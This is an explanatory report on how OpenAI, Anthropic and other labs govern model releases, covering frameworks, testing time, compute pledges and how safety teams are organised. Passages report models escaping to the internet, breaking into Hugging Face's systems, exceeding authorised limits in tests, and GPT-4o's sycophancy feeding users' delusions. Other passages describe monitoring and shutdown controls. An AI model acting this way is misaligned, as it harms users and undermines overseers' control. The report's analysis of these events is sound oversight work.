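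| Google DeepMind | Its own evaluators, with optional outside input | Unnamed governance bodies | Unclear, possibly the same bodies | Nobody named | Governments, in some serious cases |
| Meta | Its own staff, with outside experts "where relevant" | Leaders from several disciplines | A designated leadership team | Nobody named | Not specified |
| xAI | Its own staff, possibly with outside reviewers | Nobody named | Unclear | Nobody named | Not specified |

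Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, receive the decision and the reports behind it before the company goes ahead, which gives them time to object. But under version 2.2 the company didn't need their agreement, so an objection would matter mainly because of their other powers, such as the board's power to replace the chief executive.

Anthropic's board must approve changes to the framework itself. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes and the chief executive or a delegate decides, so the person who must follow the rules can also rewrite them unless the board steps in. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that companies decide how much risk is acceptable at the planning stage. Whoever writes the thresholds therefore influences a release before anyone tests the model.

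Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards in version 3 of its framework, according to Semafor. The company still has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but more depends on that person's judgement because there are fewer fixed rules.

### Advice and vetoes

Under OpenAI's framework, the company's advisory group can recommend against a launch but can't prevent one. It also can't delay, or "filibuster", a launch by refusing to meet, because leaders may decide without it.

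Giving the safety team a veto would change whom the product team has to persuade. In the invented dispute, if the safety team only advises, the product team can argue to the chief executive that the testers are too cautious. With a veto in place, the product team has to satisfy the testers, perhaps by finding them more computers or agreeing to restrict the model's hacking abilities.

Advice still has some influence when it is recorded. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, although the company may withhold very sensitive details. A chief executive who ignores a written warning and turns out to be wrong will have to explain the decision to directors, and perhaps to a court. The warning is much easier to ignore if the chief executive expects nobody outside management to read it.

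The chief executive or his delegate also appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Members serve for one year, so someone who often recommends delays could lose her place without being dismissed, and she knows this when she writes her next recommendation. Even with good motives, the chief executive may choose people whose judgement he respects, and they are likely to tend to agree with him. An outsider therefore learns less from such a group's unanimous approval of a model than from the approval of people the chief executive didn't choose.

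There are good reasons not to give advisers a veto. A group that takes the blame for disasters but gets no credit for useful products may refuse too much. And if the final decision is the chief executive's, he is clearly responsible for it and can't claim that a committee made it. But neither is a reason to let him choose his advisers. The board could appoint them and leave the decision with him.

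OpenAI's rules also let it lower its own requirements if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. The product team, which follows rivals closely, could thus supply evidence that weakens the safety team's case. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had a similar clause.

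### How the frameworks scored

In a study at the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have managed serious risks for decades. A score of 0% means that a company doesn't mention a practice, 50% means it describes the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "may consider". Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

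Four criteria dealt with decision-making: named people responsible for each risk, a management committee dedicated to risk, a protocol for deciding whether to go ahead (a "go/no-go" decision), and a procedure for escalating incidents. The last column below gives each company's score for risk governance as a whole, which also includes audits, board oversight, transparency and workplace culture.

| Company | Named risk owners | Management risk committee | Go/no-go protocol | Risk governance overall |
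|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 0% | 75% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 25% or less | 0% | 75% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| Meta | 25% or less | 25% | 75% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% or less | 0% | 50% or more | 12% |

On escalation, Anthropic and xAI scored 50%, while Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft scored 10% or less. xAI's overall governance score is higher than Google DeepMind's, even though xAI's release protocol is much vaguer, partly because its framework is stronger on incidents and culture. The individual scores are therefore more useful than the total for determining who can stop a release.

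Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group 90% as an advisory committee but 50% for its ability to challenge management, because leaders can decide without it. OpenAI's board committee also scored 90%. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored zero for that role. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic's officer is supposed to make decisions or challenge the people who make them. If he does both, nobody else is responsible for challenging his decisions.

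The go/no-go scores are the easiest to misread. A company can score well by explaining when a model may proceed, who decides and on what basis, even if the decider isn't independent of people with a stake in the launch. For example, a company whose founder approves every model might score well if it has clear rules for those decisions.

The study assesses companies' documents rather than their conduct, as the researchers acknowledge. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its testing, despite a commitment to share results. A company with careful habits but a short framework would lose points unfairly. SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall and received 90% for its management risk committee. Readers can check that score because the reasoning is published.

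### GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its rules to a model near the highest threshold. Reuters reported that the company announced on August 7 that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. Eleven days later it announced that it was rewriting its framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest planned training run on hold.

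Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a significant number of projects involving Astra or cyber research remained paused until they met a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said this would take "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Her title covers both research and safety, so it is hard to describe the pause as one group stopping another.

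On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing it to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities.

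The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company also writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. Under that practice, the August warning might already have required a complete halt, but OpenAI announced only partial pauses. This doesn't prove that it broke the rule, since it may have specified the safeguards quickly. But OpenAI decides what those safeguards are, so it also decides when the halt ends. In April 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model became this capable, but Astra reached that level before the update.

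Under the framework, the advisory group should have assessed Astra and made a recommendation, Altman or his delegate should have decided, and the board's committee could have reviewed the decision. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the recommendation or disclosed any disagreement within the group or action by the committee. The status of the Preparedness team, which gathers the evidence, is also disputed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI denies having dissolved it.

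Commercial motives could explain the restricted release about as well as concern for safety could. OpenAI was preparing to go public, and it could sell Astra to most customers while withholding the abilities most likely to cause a scandal. Legal risk could also explain it. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. That is a small sum for OpenAI, but the victims of a serious cyberattack could sue for far more.

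The pauses are somewhat better evidence of concern about safety because they held up training and the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed. Still, a company worried mainly about lawsuits might have taken the same precautions. A dated recommendation from the advisory group would help show which concern was behind them, particularly if the group asked for restrictions before lawyers or product managers did.

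### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, confirmed that the company was holding the model back to have more time to meet its safety standards.

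OpenAI could limit the danger from Astra's hacking skills by choosing who was allowed to use them. Restricting access helps much less when a model exceeds its instructions, since even an honest customer might be unable to prevent it. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for staying within limits. However, staff can argue that a powerful model won't cause harm on its own by showing that it consistently follows instructions, and the failed tests would have undermined that argument.

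On September 20 an OpenAI research model in training exploited a misconfigured network service to get limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reported that the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It isn't clear whether the research model was a version of GPT-6.1 Astra, or whether the incident affected the decision to shelve the release.

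The available accounts attribute that decision to OpenAI as a whole. The November post explains that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee, which leaves open whether either body took part here. The testers clearly influenced the decision, because their results were the only stated reason to wait, but they could have done so without any right to stop the launch.

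Safety is a more convincing explanation here than in the first case, because OpenAI gave up a planned release instead of selling a restricted version. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports the company's claim that its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, though OpenAI has an interest in making its restraint look like a sacrifice. OpenAI also had sound commercial reasons to wait. Few businesses want an agent that ignores its permissions, and the company already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. If the model had later done damage, its lawyers would also have struggled to defend launching it despite failed tests.

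### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI appears to have held a review in both Astra cases, but an earlier approval body, the Deployment Safety Board, had trouble getting launches submitted to it. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up the board, with members from both companies, to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and sold products based on those models, so some of the reviewers worked for a company that would profit from a quick launch.

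In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's approval. His source was the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later acknowledged that some had included results from an early version, and that the board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand.

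Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, describes similar problems inside OpenAI. Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that only one had been approved. Later, Altman reportedly told Mira Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need to go through the joint board. She checked with the company's top lawyer, who didn't know where Altman had got that impression.

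In these accounts, nobody had to overrule the joint board. Microsoft could start a test without it, and OpenAI's directors relied on the chief executive to tell them what the joint board had approved. If GPT-4 Turbo really was exempt, the joint board's opinion of it would not have mattered. Accounts from people who had fallen out with Altman may be unfair to him, but Microsoft's admission doesn't depend on them.

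OpenAI's current framework addresses part of this problem by having the advisory group now decide whether an unclear case needs review. But someone still has to bring the case to the group, and leaders can still act without the group. An approval rule is much harder to avoid if the launch software won't run until the approver has entered a decision.

### Rules for internal use

Rules for using a model inside the company are generally weaker than those for public release. Internal use has no launch date to prompt a review, and the model-building teams who benefit from it may also judge whether a model is ready for their colleagues.

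OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers an agent used only inside the company if the agent is a substantial advance in capability. A model with High cyber capability also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. The company's narrower *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models released to the public, and internal ones only "in some cases", when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. This wording is surprisingly cautious, given that California requires large developers' frameworks to address internal use.

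The gap mattered in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave this explanation.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules. It trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. It also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research project's model from producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction. IT之家 reports that the control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own way to shut the model down.

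This gives more power to whoever may issue the instruction. A safety employee who can issue it without permission can halt an experiment that a much more senior researcher wants to continue. If she needs an executive's permission, the 35 seconds begin only after she has reached the executive. OpenAI has published how fast the system works, but it doesn't seem to have said who can use it.

Leaders can also intervene before there is a model to review. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision the company said was unrelated to any safety incident. Delaying this early avoids a later argument over a finished product that customers are waiting for, but leaders have to decide before they can test the model.

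### Evaluators from outside

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged to match this at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could see a model during training and internal use. They would also depend less on the company's summary than a board committee that has to ask executives for reports.

As of early December, neither company appears to have published results from such an arrangement or explained what happens if an evaluator objects to a launch. Access alone would give the evaluator only informal influence. For more, she would need the right to delay the release, or at least to tell the board and the public what she had found.

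In the study by Stelling and colleagues, all 12 companies' frameworks scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Anthropic committed to outside reviews about once a year, but these would check whether it had followed its procedure, not whether its decisions were sound. An evaluator whose contract the company can end has much the same problem as an adviser whom the chief executive appoints. A government or an industry body could pay the evaluator instead, but the evaluator would still need the company's cooperation to see anything.

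OpenAI's latest proposal would create a lot of work for embedded evaluators. InfoCom reported on December 1 that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI has published perplexity scores for its own models, but nobody outside the company can check them for now because they come from internal code.

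## How deadlines, computing power and test results shape the decision

Much of what determines a release happens before the approver is asked to decide. Executives set a launch date, infrastructure staff divide up the computing power, and testers choose which dangers to look for. A tester with two days and a few spare chips will write a less thorough report than one with two months.

### A fixed date or a finished test

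Suppose the chief executive in the invented dispute announces that the model will launch in three weeks and tells the safety team to test what it can by then. The launch will go ahead unless someone gives her a good reason to stop it. The testers have to find a serious problem and be ready to defend their finding, and they have nothing to show from a test they haven't finished.

Suppose she announces instead that the model will launch once the safety team finishes its tests. The product team now has to show that the tests are complete, or that the remaining ones aren't worth the wait. An unclear result delays the launch, which would have gone ahead under a fixed date.

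Both approaches lead to the same decision if the tests find an obvious danger. They differ when there is little evidence, which is common for a model that is only a few weeks old. Delay also becomes harder as a fixed release date approaches, because sales staff make promises to customers and marketing staff book events. By the time the testers report, acting on their findings may be far harder than it would have been a month earlier.

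A company that waits for testers to finish may wait indefinitely, because they can always think of another test. The two teams could agree in advance on which tests to run and what result would be good enough, but to do that they would need to know how much testing a given danger requires.

### How many conversations are enough

Suppose a model gives a harmful response once in every 10,000 conversations on average. The chance that a set of test conversations includes at least one such response is:

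P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a model has a 0.0001 probability of giving a harmful response in any one conversation. The chance that n test conversations all go well is then 0.9999^n, so testers have about a 39% chance of seeing the fault at least once in 5,000 conversations and about an 86% chance in 20,000. If they can hold 1,000 conversations each working day, the smaller test takes one week and the larger takes four.

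The formula holds only if every conversation has the same chance of going wrong and the outcome of one doesn't affect another. Applying the answer to a launch also means assuming that the test conversations resemble those of real users and that testers recognise every harmful response they see. The last assumption is optimistic, so the table also shows the result if they recognise only half.

| Test conversations | Chance of finding the fault | Chance if testers recognise half of harmful responses |
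|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 39% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 20,000 | 86% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 78% |

If an infrastructure manager gives the testers half the machines they need for four weeks of testing, the testers run 10,000 conversations instead of 20,000. Their chance of missing the fault rises from 14% to 37%, although the manager may have expressed no opinion about the launch.

Whether a clean test result is enough to justify a launch depends on the burden of proof. If 5,000 test conversations produce no harmful response, the true rate of harmful responses could still plausibly be as high as 6 in 10,000. (As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n clean tests is about 3/n, with 95% confidence.) When the launch date is fixed, the product team can present this result as a reason to launch, but if the company has to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000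 clean conversations.

Skilled testers can find faults faster if they know which kinds of question cause trouble. If a fault appears in one in 1,000 conversations involving those questions, testers have a more than 99% chance of seeing it in 5,000 of these conversations. But they may learn little more from 5,000 slightly reworded versions of one question than from a few dozen different questions.

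### GPT-4o in May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to use its Preparedness Framework, and the company's leaders set the launch date before the tests began. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that some safety staff had been pressured to hurry, citing three people familiar with the matter. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Testers fitted the framework's evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees, and OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party.

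The party suggests that leaders treated launching as the default, but it is weak evidence of recklessness, because employees expected the model to pass. A member of OpenAI's Preparedness team, who spoke anonymously, said that a week was long enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed". His team had rehearsed for weeks and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the deadline would leave the group limited time to analyse the results.

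In April he had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Test results could therefore change which version OpenAI launched, but probably not the date. The plan was reasonable, since executives can accept a warning more easily if they don't have to cancel an event. But it would work only if the tests revealed the problem before launch day.

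OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful. She added that OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests and initially held back some multimedia features. OpenAI also reported that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess GPT-4o's risks, and that it had used weaknesses in earlier versions to build its tests.

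These accounts are mostly compatible. OpenAI could have tested earlier versions thoroughly and still rushed the tests of the final one. How much the rush mattered depends on how much the final model differed from the earlier versions, which outsiders can't judge. The disputed later analysis of GPT-4o's persuasiveness is the best reason to doubt that a week was enough. Even if the model was safe, as OpenAI maintained, the tests before launch had apparently not settled whether it was.

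A few days after the launch, Altman and Greg Brockman publicly described the opposite approach. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* reports that they wrote that OpenAI didn't yet know when it would meet its safety bar for releases, and that it was fine "if that pushes out release timelines". Held also committed the company to allowing more time for testing in future.

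### Testing time since GPT-4o

Less than a year later, the *Financial Times* reported that testing time had shrunk. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for a newer model, o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the newspaper's eight sources described fewer resources and less thorough tests. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reports that testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work, which makes the shorter schedule more worrying.

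The length of a testing period can be misleading, though. GPT-4's testers had to invent many of their methods, while o3's could reuse existing tests and run them in parallel on more computers. A team that can run 20,000 automated conversations overnight doesn't need four weeks for them. Automation helps less when a person has to notice something unexpected, or when a trial depends on how long volunteers take to learn a task. The eight sources' complaint about resources is therefore more informative than the number of days.

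By 2026 OpenAI's testing looked better relative to other companies'. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. The index credited its broader set of evaluations and its work with a variety of outside testers. The same month, an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Running more kinds of tests than its rivals didn't ensure that OpenAI understood what the model could do, or that the tests themselves were safe to run.

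### The promised 20% of computing power

Safety teams also need chips for research that may not affect a launch for years. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would do much of the work.

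*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen sources who said the team never received anything close to that share. The team got a much smaller allocation through OpenAI's normal quarterly review of computing budgets. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity, but leaders routinely refused this team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to requests for comment.

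Murati had also delayed products she thought weren't ready, so an executive could be cautious about launches and still refuse chips for long-term safety research. The shortage probably had little effect on the tests of GPT-4o, because Superalignment was studying future systems. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. If so, it could affect later releases, because safety staff would lack methods they might otherwise have developed.

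Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped working at the company after the board reversed its decision. They believed he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. But another source said the problems had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, the team's budget depended heavily on Sutskever's standing with executives, despite the public promise.

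OpenAI's leaders had some reason to resist, because a fifth of the chips would have been an enormous share for a team of only about 25 people. But they must have known this when they made the promise. The promise was also open to interpretation. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

Growth in OpenAI's computing power widens the gap between these readings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that the company had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 20,600 chips. Using that many continuously would have taken about 5% of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 and 1.2% in 2025. If the promise meant 5% a year, the 2025 share would be 0.3%. These figures are rough, since OpenAI made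 the promise in the middle of 2023 and "secured" may have included chips on order. Still, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while the share of its chips used for safety research shrank rapidly.

In 2024 OpenAI described its 20% computing commitment more broadly. A group of senators asked how the company would meet the commitment or, if it wouldn't, what percentage it was devoting instead (Senator Brian Schatz's office, *Letter to OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it would continue to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Altman then wrote that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted in NDTV's article of the same title.

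The original announcement partly supports him, because OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI limited the 20% to work on controlling superintelligent systems, and described this work as additional to making current products such as ChatGPT safer. If it now counts filters and tests for current products, it can reach 20% much more easily. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how much computing power it has delivered.

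AI companies don't seem to publish the share of their computing power that goes to safety, so there is little better evidence for 2025 and 2026. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* estimates the focus on safety indirectly, by using an AI model to sort the titles of research published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But a title doesn't show how many chips a project used, and safety research may be easier to publish than work that rivals could copy.

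Safety work at OpenAI did gain resources after the Hugging Face breach, when the company accepted monitoring of models at work that adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. This 20% is separate from the 2023 promise, and researchers can't use it for their own experiments. Safety staff may find it easier to win resources after a public failure, when executives can weigh the request against a loss they have already suffered.

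Model-building teams compete for chips with the teams that run products for customers. Epoch AI found that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between research and development and running its products. The products had used a smaller share the year before. When a product team attracts more users, it therefore leaves fewer chips for all researchers, including those who study safety.

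### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of its flattering GPT-4o update left out which teams had disagreed before the launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) provides much of this missing information, drawing on *The New York Times*' interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

Engineers built many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day. Return rates had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and OpenAI used them to help choose the model. Turley's team had wanted this measure, but the idea was controversial when OpenAI began tracking use in detail two years earlier,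 in early 2023. Turley recalled colleagues asking why it mattered whether people used the product.

The doubts came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. It thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users excessively. The team had itself spent years making ChatGPT warmer, so the dispute was mostly between people who were all trying to improve the product.

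Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, as this kind of flattery is called, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal test results. In that case, people at OpenAI had identified the fault by name, but those making the decision may have received only a vague complaint that the model felt wrong.

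Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI's launch process still had none, so the doubters couldn't easily have countered the A/B test with a result of their own. A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped them either, because it would still have counted successful flattery as a good result and only shown more precisely that users liked HH.

Return rates were also a questionable sign of benefit. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, but it is still a good reason not to treat frequent visits as proof of benefit.

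OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its process. It added sycophancy tests to its launch checks, planned an optional early trial for some users, and promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It also committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence, which matters most here because a team like Model Behavior would no longer need quantitative results to argue against a launch. The team would still have to persuade whoever decides that its judgement is right.

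The immediate fix was less complete than it looked. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had described as too sycophantic. The company didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August, was less validating and better at recognising signs of mental illness.

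In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", warning staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The product team was still pursuing a measure much like the one on which HH had done well, though the memo doesn't show that anyone weakened a safeguard to meet the goal.

### The case for releasing sooner

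The flattering update also provides an argument for releasing models quickly. Within a day or two, users noticed the flattery that OpenAI's formal tests had missed. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night after the launch and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps it find subtle problems that its evaluations don't cover. Its leaders had long believed that people should get AI early, partly so that users would expose its flaws quickly.

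One argument for releasing a model sooner is that internal tests can miss rare faults that wide use would reveal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each had only one conversation, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 50,000 times a week, while internal testers with 20,000 conversations would have a 14% chance of never seeing it. Delay can also leave people with a worse model. Holding back GPT-5 for another month of tests would have kept users on GPT-4o, which was more likely to encourage their delusions.

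But wide use reveals a fault only if someone notices and reports it. People complained about absurd praise for bad business ideas, but a person whose chatbot encourages a delusion may think it is working well. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from such users. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but weren't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that *The New York Times* had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

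The argument for speed is also weaker when a company can't undo the harm. OpenAI could withdraw a model that flattered users, but withdrawing a model wouldn't take back instructions that had already helped someone make a weapon. Companies that let anyone download a model, as Meta and DeepSeek have done, can't recall the copies if they later find a fault.

A gradual release can reveal some of the faults that wide use would, while exposing fewer people to them. If 100,000 people each have one conversation with a new model, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will almost certainly appear, and about ten people will encounter it, compared with 50,000 in the first week of a full launch. But someone has to check those conversations for that kind of harm, and in April 2025 OpenAI was mainly checking whether people liked the answers and came back.

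## Separate safety teams and safety staff inside other teams

A tester who finds a serious fault in a model normally tells her manager first. If he runs a safety team, he has good reason to pass the news on. If he is responsible for training the model, he can probably fix the fault sooner, but he may be reluctant to report it if he has promised colleagues that the model will be ready by Friday. Reporting lines (who reports to whom) therefore affect what the chief executive knows when she decides on a release.

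### Three arrangements

A company can put its safety staff in a separate team whose head reports to the chief executive, or place them inside the research and product teams whose work they check. It can also combine the two, usually with safety engineers in each team and a small central group that sets standards and reviews results. The table describes a typical version of each arrangement.

| | Separate safety team | Safety staff inside other teams | Mix |
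|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets priorities | Head of safety | Head of research or product | Central group for required tests, local managers for the rest |
| Who reviews performance | Head of safety | Research or product manager | Usually the local manager, sometimes with comments from the central group |
| Who controls the budget | Head of safety, within a sum the chief executive approves | Head of research or product | Local managers and the central group each control part |
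| Who hears bad news | Head of safety, then the chief executive | Manager of the team that built the model or product | Local manager, with a second route through the central group |

Suppose that in the invented dispute, a tester discovers that the new model can break into hospital networks. If she works on a separate safety team, she tells the head of safety, who can tell the chief executive the same day. But she may have received the model only when training ended, and a fix could then take weeks. A tester who works on the team building the model might have noticed the problem a month earlier and persuaded a colleague to change the training data. But if her manager thought the problem was minor, the chief executive might never hear about it.

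When a company has both a central safety group and safety staff inside other teams, a tester on a research team can report a problem to the central group as well as to her manager, but she may be afraid to. If the research manager decides her pay and promotion, she risks her career by reporting something he wants to keep quiet. The company could reduce that risk by having the central group write part of her performance review.

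Separate teams can also be less independent than they look. OpenAI's Superalignment team had its own leaders, and the company had publicly promised it chips, but the team still had to ask the vice president of research for more computing power.

### Early access and unwelcome findings

The main argument for putting safety staff alongside model builders is that they see problems early and can help fix them. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that a central team can also become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget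 them.

The argument for independent safety teams is that people should be able to report findings their managers don't want. A researcher whose boss is judged on the speed of training may keep a doubtful result to herself, even if nobody asks her to. Critics of integration also argue that a dedicated team is the best way to get resources for safety and a place in important meetings, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

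OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update supports the arguments for both embedded and separate safety staff. The Model Behavior team noticed the flattery because it worked on ChatGPT's tone every day, but its doubts didn't outweigh a favourable A/B test. This favours a mix, since working closely with a product seems to help people find faults and independence seems to help them be listened to. However, a central group that relies on staff in other teams for information may learn only what their managers let them write down.

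### OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has repeatedly closed safety teams and moved their work elsewhere. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its Superalignment team, both left in May 2024. OpenAI then told Axios that it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its research teams, a change that had begun weeks earlier.

Many people who might have continued the work left OpenAI. John Schulman, who led alignment, joined Anthropic in August 2024, and Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, but if he was roughly right, OpenAI had far fewer safety staff to integrate into other teams.

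In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, the first head of its Preparedness team, to research on reasoning. Digital Watch's *OpenAI announces major reorganisation to bolster AI safety measures* describes the change as part of a plan to unify safety work, with Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng taking over the team. But a former senior employee told the newsletter Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If the former employee was right, the team lost most of its influence, even though an organisation chart would have shown only a change of leader.

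OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of the work people do. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and other departments absorbed the team. He wrote that no frontier laboratory was ready for AGI, and that he was leaving partly because of limits on what he could publish. The team doesn't seem to have been responsible for approving launches, so breaking it up reduced internal criticism more than it weakened control over releases.

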